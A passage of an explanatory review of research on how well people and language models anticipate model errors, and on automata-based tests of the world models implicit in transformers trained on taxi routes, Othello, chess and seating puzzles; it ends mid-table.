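*The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) used 12 types of task, each in an easy and a difficult version, and reports that people overestimate the benefits of AI on simple tasks. This can happen even when the AI makes no errors, because it can save little time on a task that takes a person a minute.

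### Reading a model's confidence

A user who can't predict a model's errors might still recognize them from the answer. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) tests this by comparing a model's confidence in an answer with the confidence of people who read the answer and the model's explanation. It uses expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, with larger groups counting for more. If people are 90% confident in 100 answers and 70 are right, the error for that group is 0.20.

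The error was much lower for the models' confidence than for people's, across models and on both multiple-choice and short-answer questions. People were mostly too confident on the multiple-choice questions. So the models had information about their likely errors that their ordinary explanations didn't convey to readers.

To help people decide which answers to trust, a model's confidence has to tend to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Low calibration error alone doesn't ensure this. A model that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence in every answer has zero calibration error, but its confidence doesn't help the reader tell which answers are wrong.

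### Teaching people a model's failure patterns

Another remedy is to tell people where a model tends to fail. In 2023, researchers tried this with GPT-3.5-turbo and questions from MMLU, but people who had learned its failure patterns answered no more accurately with its help. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, suspected that accuracy was the wrong measure, because someone may learn not to trust the model on a question and still not know the answer.

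They first checked whether there were patterns worth teaching. For a group of questions on one topic, they calculated

coverage = wrong answers in the group / all the model's wrong answers,

error ratio = wrong answers in the group / right answers in the group.

High coverage means the lesson would prevent many errors, and a high error ratio means it wouldn't often stop people from using the model where it is right. The researchers considered a topic worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning the model gets at least one in three of the topic's questions wrong.

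On 4,900 school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5-turbo had five such topics, which together accounted for 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o had one, so someone who learned that lesson perfectly would avoid only 11.2% of its errors. Such simple lessons may become less useful as models improve, but two models are too few to establish a trend, and a lower threshold would add topics.

To measure the effect of teaching, Stringham and colleagues asked 20 people whether they would use the model on each of 20 MMLU questions. Participants could answer yes, no, or uncertain. They then learned descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses, practised with feedback, and answered the same questions again. Eighteen of the 20 got better at anticipating the model's errors. The average improvement was 0.88 standard deviations, a large effect.

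Results varied by subject, and on some subjects people did worse after the lesson:

| Subject | Accuracy before teaching | Accuracy after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| Elementary mathematics | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| High-school statistics | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Machine learning | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Moral scenarios | 0.64 | 0.12 |

Predictions improved almost only in subjects that the descriptions named. The researchers think people applied a lesson too widely in the others. For example, participants had learned that the model did well on questions related to sociology, and they may have counted moral dilemmas among these. They predicted failure on 16 of the moral questions before the lesson and on only three afterwards. They seem to have made the opposite mistake with machine learning and statistics, where they applied a warning about mathematical questions with calculations.

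Stringham and colleagues also included questions that matched none of the descriptions, and people recognized 63% of the time that they had learned nothing relevant. They scored zero on these questions before the lesson, but they couldn't yet have known which descriptions they would be taught, so the rise from zero exaggerates the effect of teaching. The study also had no comparison group that answered twice without a lesson, and the participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends.

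Of the questions in these user studies, the unmatched ones came closest to testing what people expect of models on unfamiliar material. The other studies used school problems, benchmark questions, parenting advice or ordinary office work. None asked people to predict how a model would do on a familiar task with a changed rule, such as addition in base 9, although such tasks produced some of the largest drops in performance.

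### Whether models can predict their own success

A user wouldn't need to learn a model's weaknesses if the model could reliably report in advance which tasks it would fail. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python programming tasks before trying it. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, though successive Claude models did improve.

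A user can adjust for only one of these two faults. If a model's estimates are always 30 points too high, someone who knows this can subtract 30. But if the model gives the same estimate to tasks it will solve and tasks it will fail, the user can't tell them apart by adjusting the estimate.

In another experiment, the researchers offered each model a series of nine contracts. Accepting one earned $1 if the model solved the task and cost $1 if it failed, so a contract was worth accepting if the chance of success was above 50%. The model could solve half of the tasks the researchers chose, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, and perfect foresight would earn an average of 50 cents per contract. The results of earlier contracts stayed in the prompt, so the model could learn from them.

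GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates and made almost no profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became more cautious and turned down the tasks it was less sure of. By the fifth contract it was accepting only about half the time, and its profits rose, although it hadn't become better at telling which tasks it could solve. All the models still predicted success more than half the time after failing half the tasks. Their decisions were roughly rational given these estimates, so the poor results came from the estimates.

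Barkan and colleagues expected models to predict their own success better once they had started on a task. They tested this on 499 multi-step software problems from SWE-bench Verified, asking each model after every step to estimate how likely it was to succeed. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Models that reason before answering did no better than the others. The researchers had turned this reasoning off in the single-step experiments, because a model could otherwise have solved the task before giving its estimate.

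The newest models they tested were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, so later ones may do better. The results are compatible with the finding that models' confidence is better calibrated than their readers'. That study measured confidence in answers the model had already given, mostly to short questions, while these estimates were about programs the model hadn't yet written.

### Researchers who use models in place of people

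Some social scientists have started using language models in place of human subjects, because models are cheaper and answer immediately. They check that a model's answers match people's in one study, then assume the match will hold in the next. As in the 2024 survey, people are generalizing from a few answers, but here they are experts, and their published results depend on the generalization.

One basis for this practice was a finding that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated with people's at 0.95. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) took 30 of these scenarios and changed a few words in each to alter its meaning. They asked 374 people to rate either the original or the altered versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). They also gave both versions to four models, including CENTAUR, a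 version of Llama 3.1 70B fine-tuned on about 10 million human responses from 160 psychology experiments.

| Change to the scenario | People's average rating | GPT-4o-mini's average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigning to release "wrongfully" → "rightfully" convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to "shame" → "shave" him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Setting traps to kill "stray cats" → "rats" | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |

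On the original scenarios, the models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 to 0.99. On the altered ones, the correlations fell to between 0.46 and 0.64, and CENTAUR did no better than the Llama model it was built from. When the wording changed, people's ratings moved by an average of 2.20 points, compared with 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini and 1.25 for CENTAUR. The models' instructions said that strange words were intentional, so any model that treated the changes as typing errors was not following its instructions.

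The high correlation on the original scenarios was also weaker evidence than it looked. People's average ratings of these scenarios were all either above 2.3 or below −1.9, so a rater who gave every good deed one score and every bad deed another would have reached a correlation of 0.99. The original test therefore showed little more than that the models could tell good deeds from bad ones. Many altered scenarios fell in the middle of the scale, which made the test harder, so unfamiliar wording may not explain the whole drop. But the added difficulty can't explain why GPT-4o-mini gave equally favorable ratings to freeing the innocent and freeing the guilty.

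Schröder and colleagues conclude that models generalize to similar text and not to similar meaning, and that psychologists shouldn't use them as participants. The first claim is too broad because the study tested only four models, none of them a reasoning model, and two of them, Llama and CENTAUR, responded to many of the changes. The advice to psychologists requires only the weaker claim that a model that agrees with people on one set of scenarios may not agree with them on another.

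Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, reach a similar conclusion by a statistical argument. They call the usual practice "validate-then-simulate" and argue that no amount of agreement on earlier tasks can rule out systematic errors on a new one. The largest comparison they cite covered 156 published studies. In it, language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects that the original studies found in people, but the models also produced significant effects in up to 83% of cases where people had shown none.

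If a single model had both of these rates, a significant result from it would be almost no help in predicting whether people would show the effect. But the two figures are maximums and may come from different models, and some of the original studies may have had too few participants to detect a real effect.

Hullman and colleagues prefer to combine the two sources of data. In the simplest version, researchers collect a model's answers for many cases and people's answers for a random sample of those cases. They then add the average difference between people and the model on the sample to the model's overall average. If the model's average rating is 3.8, and people rate the sampled cases 1.5 points lower than it does, the corrected average is 2.3. The correction removes the model's average error however large it is. It saves money only if the difference is fairly stable from case to case, because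 otherwise researchers need nearly as many human answers as they would without the model. They also need human answers for each new kind of question, since a correction measured on one kind may be wrong for another.

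## 2024: checking a model's implied map with automata theory

If a model's answers all fit one consistent picture of a situation, people would need to check it less on each new kind of question. Researchers can test for this consistency in games and street maps because the rules determine which sequences of moves are legal. Vafa and colleagues designed such a test in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They found that models that almost never made an illegal move could still fail it badly, and researchers have since disputed why.

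### Finite automata

Vafa and colleagues assume that the world behind the sequences is a deterministic finite automaton. This is the kind of finite-state system described earlier, in which each token leads from a given state to exactly one next state. The formal definition has five parts, which are easy to see in the earlier example of a walker on a line of five positions:

| Part | Meaning | For the walker |
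|---|---|---|
| Q | The set of states | Positions 1 to 5, plus a "reject" state |
| Σ | The set of tokens | L, S and R |
| δ | The rule for the next state | δ(2, R) = 3, δ(1, L) = reject |
| q₀ | The start state | Position 1 |
| F | The accepting states | Positions 1 to 5 |

No token leads out of the reject state, so a sequence with one illegal call stays illegal whatever follows. Othello and navigating a city also fit this definition.

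A model recovers the automaton if, after every legal sequence, it allows exactly the continuations that are legal from the state that sequence reaches. A language model gives every token some probability, so the researchers count a continuation as allowed if each of its tokens has a probability above a small threshold ε, usually 0.01.

They prove that a model recovers the automaton if and only if it allows all the legal next tokens, and no others, after every legal sequence. Perfect results on a next-token test would therefore be enough to establish recovery, but they use a simple game to show that nearly perfect results are not.

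### Passing the next-token test without a board

In cumulative Connect-4, two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns until the grid is full. Getting four in a row doesn't end the game. The state is the number of discs in each column, and a move is illegal only if its column is full.

A model that ignores the moves so far and gives each column a probability of 1/7 contains no information about the board, but on a grid with 1,000 rows it passes the next-token test in more than 99% of states. Each column can hold anything from 0 to 1,000 discs, so the share of states with no full column is (1000/1001)⁷, or 99.3%, and any move is legal in all of these.

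The next-token test is this easy because very different boards can have the same legal next moves. Vafa and colleagues give an example of two boards where any sequence of fewer than four moves is either legal on both or illegal on both. Even at 29 moves, about 8.8 × 10²⁷ sequences are legal on both.

### The Myhill-Nerode boundary

In the 1950s, John Myhill and Anil Nerode defined two sequences as equivalent if exactly the same continuations are legal after both. They proved that a finite automaton can describe a language if and only if the language's sequences fall into a finite number of groups, each made up of equivalent sequences. The smallest such automaton has one state for each group, so two sequences lead to the same state only if they are equivalent. For any two different states, at least one continuation is legal from one but not the other, though it may be long.

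On the walker's line, positions 2 and 3 have the same legal next calls, but some longer sequences are legal from only one of them. "Left, left" is legal from 3 but takes a walker at 2 off the end. "Right, right, right" takes a walker from 2 to 5 but is illegal from 3. Only "left, left" distinguishes the positions among the nine possible two-call sequences, so a test that tried one of the nine at random would usually miss the difference.

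Vafa and colleagues call the continuations that are legal from both states the Myhill-Nerode interior. The Myhill-Nerode boundary contains the minimal continuations that are legal from the first state but illegal from the second, meaning those that end at the first call that is illegal from the second state. With 3 as the first state and 2 as the second, the boundary contains LL, SLL, LSL and longer sequences. It doesn't contain LLR, because LL already separates the two states.

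### Compression and distinction

A model's boundary between two sequences is the set of minimal continuations it allows after the first but not after the second. Vafa and colleagues compare this boundary with the true one in two situations.

If both sequences lead to the same state, the true boundary is empty, and anything in the model's boundary is an error. The model scores 1 on a pair of sequences if its boundary is empty and 0 if it isn't, and compression precision is the average of these scores over many states. For example, SSR and RRL both end at position 2. A model that allows "left, right" after one of them but not after the other scores 0 on this pair.

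If the sequences lead to different states, the model gets two scores. Distinction recall is the share of the true boundary that the model also treats as separating the two sequences. Distinction precision is the share of the model's boundary that does separate the states. For example, compare SRR, which ends at 3, with SSR, which ends at 2, using continuations of up to three calls. The true boundary is LL, SLL and LSL. If the model's boundary is LL and RS, its recall is 1/3 because it includes only one of the three true members, and its precision is 1/2 because RS is legal from both positions.

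Both kinds of test are needed. The model that ignores the Connect-4 board treats all sequences alike, so it would get a perfect compression score but a distinction recall of 0 for every pair of states.

Listing every continuation is impossible for most worlds, so the researchers sample them. To test compression, they have the model generate 30 continuations of the first sequence. The pair passes only if the model gives every token in those continuations a probability above ε after the second sequence. To test distinction recall on the street map, they check true continuations of up to five turns.

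### Taxi rides in Manhattan

The main experiment used a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence consisted of an origin, a destination, a list of turns, each in one of eight compass directions, and an end marker. The state was the taxi's current intersection and its destination.

Vafa and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on each of three datasets of routes through the city. The first had 2.9 million shortest paths between the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides. The second had 31 million "noisy" shortest paths, which they made by adding random delays to the streets, as if from traffic, and finding the quickest routes again. The third had 91 million random walks. They tested the transformers on origin-destination pairs that weren't in the training data.

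The models seemed to do very well. Between 96% and 99% of the routes they produced were valid, and 97% of those from the shortest-path model really were the shortest. The two older tests also gave high scores, but the new ones didn't:

| Training routes | Legal next turn | State probe | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
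| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The model trained on random walks distinguished different states almost perfectly, but for half of the states it allowed different continuations after two routes to the same place. These differences appeared only further along the route, so the model's compression score was 100% when the researchers looked just one turn ahead.

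The random-walk model had far more training routes than the shortest-path model and was much larger, with 1.5 billion parameters instead of 89 million. But size and quantity of data are unlikely to explain its advantage. The model for noisy shortest paths also had 1.5 billion parameters, and it trained on more tokens, about 8.4 billion over five passes through its data, compared with 4.7 billion in the random-walk model's single pass. The kind of route seems to matter more, perhaps because random walks reach each intersection in so many different ways.

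### Redrawing the map

The researchers had each model produce routes between 6,400 random pairs of intersections, then used an algorithm to draw the street map its routes implied. The algorithm keeps the intersections in their real locations and follows real streets as long as the turns are legal. When it meets an illegal turn, it adds a false street in the stated direction, choosing the end point that makes as many of the following turns as possible work. In the main version, no intersection can have more than four outgoing streets, and no street can be longer than half a mile.

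The map for the random-walk model contained streets labelled northwest that ran east, and others that could exist only as flyovers above the rest of the city. The algorithm couldn't fit 1,987 of the 6,400 routes into the map.

Vafa and colleagues also checked whether a few errors would ruin any map drawn this way. They took correct routes and changed the direction of a turn in 20% of them, to match the share of the model's own routes that were invalid. The map drawn from these routes looked much more like Manhattan than the model's map did, so isolated errors at the model's rate don't produce such a distorted map.

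However, the control tests only one kind of error, a changed turn after which the rest of the route still fits the taxi's true position. A model with a perfect map could instead lose track of the taxi's position and give turns that would be right somewhere else. Those turns would also force the algorithm to draw false streets, but the control doesn't include them.

The random pairs were also harder than those the models had trained on. Only 65% to 80% of the models' routes between them were valid, compared with over 95% for familiar kinds of pair. But this doesn't fully explain the incoherent maps, because the maps the researchers drew from 50,000 routes between familiar kinds of pair were incoherent too.

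### Detours

To see whether these faults matter in practice, the researchers introduced detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's choice with a random legal turn and let the model continue from there. They always made sure that the taxi could still reach its destination. The table gives the share of routes that were valid:

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
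|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |

The shortest-path data average about 38 turns per route, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, roughly a third of such routes would include at least one. The share of valid routes fell by 30 percentage points, so if the test routes were of similar length, most of those with even one detour must have failed.

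In a second version, the researchers replaced the model's choice with the legal turn to which it had assigned the lowest probability. The results were similar, except that the random-walk model fell further at the highest detour rate, to 0.51. Detours most affected the models that did worst on compression and distinction. With only three models, this is limited evidence that the new scores predict such failures, but the next-token test did not predict them.

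### Othello

Vafa and colleagues also tested the two Othello networks described earlier, one trained on championship games and the other on random legal moves. The championship network had a compression precision of 0.00, a distinction precision of 0.65 and a distinction recall of 0.27. The random-move network scored 0.98, 0.99 and 1.00 on the same measures.

The researchers found the same contrast when they tested detours, replacing some of each network's moves with random legal ones. With 10% of moves replaced, only 5% of the championship network's games remained valid. At least 96% of the synthetic network's games were valid at every replacement rate up to 50%.

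The synthetic network thus passes a stricter test than probes and single-tile edits, even though researchers found that it relies on many partial rules. A large enough collection of such rules can apparently treat different routes to the same board almost alike, at least on the boards in this test. The researchers found those boards by simulating 1,000 random games and keeping positions that occurred in at least two of them. Random games diverge quickly, so most of these positions must come from the first few moves. The sampled continuations extend into the later game, but the test provides little evidence about boards that can be reached by two long, very different sequences.

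### Seating puzzles

The third application tested ordinary language models on puzzles about three people in three seats. Here a state is the set of seating arrangements still possible after the statements so far. A new statement is valid if at least one of these arrangements agrees with it.

For example, "A is sitting in seat 2" leaves two arrangements, BAC and CAB. "B is two seats away from C" leaves the same two, because B and C must then take the outer seats. The two statements lead to the same state, so after either one, a model should accept "B is sitting in seat 1" and reject "B is sitting in seat 2".

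Vafa and colleagues first asked eight models to solve seating puzzles whose statements determined who sat in every seat. Then they gave each model two sets of statements that led to the same state and asked, for each set, whether a further statement was possible. They tried five further statements per state and counted the state as a failure if the model's answers for the two sets differed on any of them.

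| Model | Puzzles solved | Compression precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 0.77 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 1.5 72B | 0.88 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 1.5 110B | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| GPT-3.5 turbo | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

According to the study's text, no model had a compression precision above 40%, and an appendix lowers this limit to 0.35, but the study's table lists 0.53 for Qwen 1.5 110B. The appendix's limit is correct for the other seven models, so the researchers may have added Qwen's row later without updating the text. The conflict doesn't affect the main result, because even 0.53 is far below Qwen's 0.98 on complete puzzles.

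A low compression score can come from occasional mistakes as well as from a faulty picture of the seating, and the test can't distinguish the two. Suppose GPT-4 made independent mistakes on 16% of the yes-or-no questions. Its two answers about a given statement would then differ 27% of the time, and its answers would match on all five statements for only 21% of states, which is the score it got. The test does show that a model can solve every complete puzzle and still give inconsistent answers about incomplete ones.

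None of these models is a reasoning model, though the researchers let them work step by step before answering. Later studies that use the metrics have mostly trained small models on maps, so the seating results describe language models from 2024 and earlier.

### How much depends on the threshold

The taxi scores change a great deal with ε, the probability above which a turn counts as allowed. For the random-walk model, Vafa and colleagues report:

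| Threshold | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01% | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 0.0001% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

With a very low threshold, the model allows almost everything, so it compresses well but no longer distinguishes different states. The researchers conclude that every model is incoherent at every threshold. This is true in the sense that no model scores high on all three measures at any threshold. But the random-walk model looks much better at a threshold of 0.01% than it does from its headline score of 0.50. The result for the other two models is more secure, because their distinction recall stayed below 0.35 at every threshold and under other rules for which turns count as allowed.

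The compression test is also very strict. If each of the 30 continuations has 60 turns, the test checks 1,800 turns for every pair of routes. Even if the model gave a turn too low a probability after the second route only once in 2,600 turns, and these mismatches were independent, about half of the pairs would fail. A score of 0.50 therefore doesn't mean that the model usually gives different directions after two routes to the same place.

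In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) call the threshold "ad hoc" and propose a test that doesn't need one. They call a model sound if it chooses a legal move after every legal sequence of moves. To look for counterexamples, they had 24 chess models play against opponents that always made legal moves but tried to provoke illegal replies.

None of the models was sound. The most effective opponent chose the move that led the model to give the highest probability to an illegal reply, and it succeeded against most models in nearly every game. An opponent that used the adversarial detours from the taxi study, choosing the move the model rated least likely, did about as well as one that moved at random. It did better when the models sampled from their top four predictions instead of always playing the top one. Adversarial detours can therefore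 miss many of a model's faults.

Balogh and Jelasity also object that compression and distinction apply only to finite automata. Vafa and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work. For example, a finite automaton can't check whether brackets match at unlimited depth, because it would have to count any number of open brackets. The soundness test requires only a way to list the legal next tokens, so it could cover such cases.

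### Training on good routes and good games

Shortest-path routes, like the chess games described earlier, leave out many legal moves. The model therefore has little basis for telling a legal turn in the wrong direction from an illegal one, but the definition of recovery requires it to distinguish them. The low scores of the two shortest-path models show that a map can't be recovered from them, but not that transformers can't learn one. The same is true of the Othello network trained on championship games.

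The taxi and Othello results both suggest that random data are better for learning the rules, but the chess results seem to show the opposite. Balogh and Jelasity found that, against an opponent that moved at random, a model trained on 10 million random games made an illegal move in 67% of games, compared with only 11% for a model trained on 16 million games between people. They suspect that the second model looked sound mainly because its own moves kept the game in familiar positions. When they began each game with 60 random moves, the second model's failure rate rose to 50%.

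That is still below 67%, so unfamiliar positions don't fully explain the difference. The tests' different criteria for success may also contribute. A model trained on good games concentrates its probability on a few sensible moves, and soundness requires only that the top one is legal. Compression and distinction also penalize a model for ruling out legal but foolish moves, so such a model can do well on soundness and badly on the other two.

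In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), Teoh, Tomar and colleagues trained models on the same random walks, but for six passes through the data, because one wasn't enough for performance to settle. With ordinary next-token training, compression reached 0.65, compared with 0.50 in the original study. Some of the original failure may therefore have come from stopping training too early.

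Teoh and colleagues then also trained the network to predict its own next internal state from its current one and the next token. This raises compression because it rewards the network for carrying everything it needs in its current state, instead of looking up earlier turns. The compression score rose to 0.71, and the share of valid routes between unfamiliar pairs rose from 97.0% to 98.7%. Training the network to predict several tokens ahead did not help; its compression score was 0.64. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that this kind of training did improve compression on the taxi rides, so the evidence is mixed.

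### A wrong map or a lost position

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) argue that the random-walk model has an accurate map of Manhattan after all. They averaged the model's activations at each intersection, then used these averages to identify the taxi's position on new rides. For 99.6% of intersections, this was right at least 90% of the time. They also used the activations to predict where a legal turn would lead, with 89.2% accuracy.

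To test whether the model uses this information, they edited the activations to move the taxi from one intersection to another, with the destination one turn away from both. The model should then choose the correct turn from the new position. It did so in more than half of the trials for 94.0% of the intersections they could test.

Beckmann and colleagues trace the illegal turns to a weak record of where the taxi is. The model represents thousands of intersections as patterns in a much smaller number of dimensions, so the patterns overlap. Usually the pattern for the true position is the strongest. If it weakens, the pattern for another intersection can become stronger, and the model may output a turn that is legal there but not at the taxi's real position. Many of these mix-ups still lead to legal turns, because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar patterns.

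The signal is weakest when the taxi has already made at least 60 turns and is still at least 20 turns from its destination. Such states make up only 0.1% of states in the training data. On rides between random pairs like those used to draw the maps, they make up 5.4% of states and account for 57.4% of illegal turns. The noise control didn't imitate this kind of error.

The researchers explain the compression score in a similar way. In all 146 pairs of routes to the same place, the activations gave the correct intersection at the end of both routes, including in the 94 pairs that failed the test. The researchers then kept pairs of routes fixed and changed only the destination. Compression fell from 0.983 when the destination was one to four turns away to 0.167 when it was more than 60 turns away, because the long continuations led into the conditions in which the model loses the taxi's position.

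So a low compression score need not mean that a model represents one intersection as two. But the two routes in each pair have the same length, end point and destination, so if the model gives the same continuation different probabilities after each, the earlier route must still be affecting its predictions. Beckmann and colleagues found that the network works out the current position partly from its records of several earlier ones, which could explain this effect. When they erased those records on rides of about 30 turns, they could identify the current intersection only 14.8% of the time, down from 99.8%.

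Their explanation is also incomplete, because many failures remained when they strengthened the correct position after every turn. Compression rose from 0.524 to 0.691, and success on rides with detours rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. If the map is mostly right, training on long rides that are still far from their destination might improve such a model more than further examples of individual streets would.

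Beckmann and colleagues agree that the models trained on shortest and noisy shortest paths lack an accurate map. Only 12.7% and 17.1% of intersections, respectively, met their standard of being identifiable at least 90% of the time. These results are hard to reconcile with the original study, whose state probes identified the current intersection in more than 90% of cases in both models. The two groups used different probes. The original figure is also an average over positions on rides, so frequently visited intersections may have raised it.

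## 2025: testing what a model assumes when it learns a new task

If a taxi model has an accurate map of Manhattan, the map should help it learn other tasks. Suppose someone fine-tunes the model to predict whether a taxi is in a flood zone, using labels for only 100 routes. If the model assumes that the answer depends on where the taxi is, it will give the same answer for any two routes that end at the same corner. Compression and distinction can't test this because they use only the model's predictions of the next turn. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues introduce the inductive bias probe to test it.

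People often move from making good predictions to forming a world model. Keyon Vafa, the study's lead author, says in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* that he wanted to know whether foundation models have done so, not whether they could. The article's answer for the examples in the study is "not so much". How well the scores support that answer depends on how the probe works.

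### The procedure

One small dataset reveals little about a learner's bias, because two inputs may get the same answer by coincidence. The probe therefore uses many datasets, with labels that are random but consistent with a proposed world model. For the walker on a line of five positions, the steps are:

1. Toss a coin for each position to give it a label of 0 or 1. Every sequence of calls gets the label of the position where it ends.
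2. Choose 100 sequences at random and fine-tune a copy of the model to predict their labels.
3. Have this copy predict the labels of a separate set of held-out sequences.
4. Go back to the original model and repeat with new coin tosses, until there are 100 fine-tuned copies.
5. Sample 2,000 of the held-out sequences and check how often the copies give the same label to two that end at the same position, and to two that don't.

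The labels are deliberately meaningless, so the model can't have learned them in its original training. Any regularity in how it extends them to new sequences must come from how it groups sequences.

Let φ(x) be the state that input x leads to, and let m_D(x) be the label that the copy fine-tuned on dataset D predicts for x. The probe's two scores are

R-IB = P( m_D(x) = m_D(x′), given that φ(x) = φ(x′) ),

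D-IB = 1 − P( m_D(x) = m_D(x′), given that φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) ),

where the probabilities are over random datasets and random pairs of inputs. R-IB measures whether the model respects the state, by giving inputs in the same state the same prediction. D-IB measures whether it distinguishes states.

### Two positions and four sequences

A case with two states, positions 1 and 2 on the line, and four inputs is small enough to work out by hand. The held-out sequences SRL and RLS end at position 1, and SRS and RRL end at position 2. The learner sees the labels of two other sequences, RSL (position 1) and RSS (position 2).

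Suppose the learner ignores the position and goes by the last call. It then gives every sequence that ends in L the label of RSL, and every sequence that ends in S the label of RSS. There are four ways to label the two positions:

| Labels of positions 1 and 2 | SRL (ends at 1) | RLS (ends at 1) | SRS (ends at 2) | RRL (ends at 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
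| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

SRL and RLS end at the same position, as do SRS and RRL, but each pair's labels match in only two of the four rows, so R-IB is 0.5. The other four pairs end at different positions. Two of them, SRL with RRL and RLS with SRS, always have matching labels because they share a last call. The labels of the other two pairs match half the time. The average agreement across these four pairs is 0.75, so D-IB is 0.25.

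A learner that goes by position gets an R-IB of 1, but its D-IB is only 0.5, since two fair coins match half the time. Vafa and colleagues rescale the scores to allow for this, but they describe the scale in two contradictory ways. According to the caption of their main results, 1 is perfect and 0 is what an uninformative model would get. According to an appendix, 0 is perfect and 1 is random guessing. The appendix adds that larger values mean a stronger bias toward the state, which agrees with the caption, so the caption is very probably right. They don't print the formula. The natural choice is 2 · R-IB − 1 for the first score and 2 · D-IB for the second, which gives:

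| Learner | Agreement, same position | Agreement, different positions | Rescaled R-IB | Rescaled D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes by position | 100% | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| Goes by last call | 50% | 75% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Always answers 0 | 100% | 100% | 1 | 0 |
| Answers at random | 50% | 50% | 0 | 1 |

Neither score means much alone, because a learner that gives every input the same label has a perfect R-IB, and one that answers at random has a perfect D-IB.

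### Extrapolative predictability and the oracle

In many world models, the states are lists of numbers, such as positions and speeds, and the tasks have numerical answers. Two predictions will then rarely be exactly equal, and some pairs of states are closer than others. The general form of the probe accounts for both.

The user first chooses the admissible functions, which are the functions of the state that the world model allows as tasks. For example, one might allow only functions whose output changes by at most K when the state changes by 1. Each dataset comes from one of these functions. The extrapolative predictability of two inputs is

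Î(x, x′) = − min over h in H of E_D[ ℓ( h(m_D(x)), m_D(x′) ) ].

Here ℓ measures the size of an error, H is a set of functions that estimate the prediction for one input from the prediction for another, and E_D is the average over datasets. If three fine-tuned copies predict 1, 2 and 3 for one input and 2, 4 and 6 for another, and H contains only the function that leaves a number unchanged, the average squared error is (1 + 4 + 9)/3, and Î is about −4.7. If H also contains doubling, the error disappears and Î is 0, the highest possible value. So the choice of H determines which relations between predictions count as evidence that the model treats two inputs alike.

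A given value of Î is hard to interpret without knowing what a good learner would get. The researchers therefore compare the model with an oracle, a learner that receives the true state directly. For each dataset, the oracle picks the admissible function that fits best:

m\*_D = the g that minimizes the average of ℓ( g(φ(x)), y ) over the examples (x, y) in D.

The researchers compute the same measure from the oracle's predictions and call it I\*(x, x′). They then group pairs of inputs with similar I\* values and average the model's Î in each group. If the model extrapolates as the oracle does, the two values match in every group, and plotting one against the other gives a diagonal line.

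The general form reduces to the simpler scores when there are two labels, a finite number of states, no restriction on which functions are allowed, and a penalty of 1 for any mismatch. The oracle's value is then 0 for two inputs in the same state and −1/2 for two inputs in different states, which gives only two bands. The model's average in the first band gives R-IB and its average in the second gives D-IB, apart from a constant and a sign. Vafa and colleagues used the simpler scores for the line and for Othello, and the general form for planetary orbits.

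### Lines of two to five positions

The researchers trained a transformer, an RNN, an LSTM, Mamba and Mamba-2 on walks along lines of two, three, four and five positions. The RNN and LSTM are recurrent networks, which update a running summary after each token, and the LSTM also has gates that control what the summary keeps. Mamba and Mamba-2 are newer designs that also carry a running summary. For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned networks with random parameters in the same way.

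On the line of five positions, every trained network's top prediction was legal 100% of the time. The probe's scores were high for lines with few positions but fell as the number grew, and the transformer consistently did worst. For five positions, the scores before and after training on next-call prediction were:

| Network | R-IB, untrained | R-IB, trained | D-IB, untrained | D-IB, trained |
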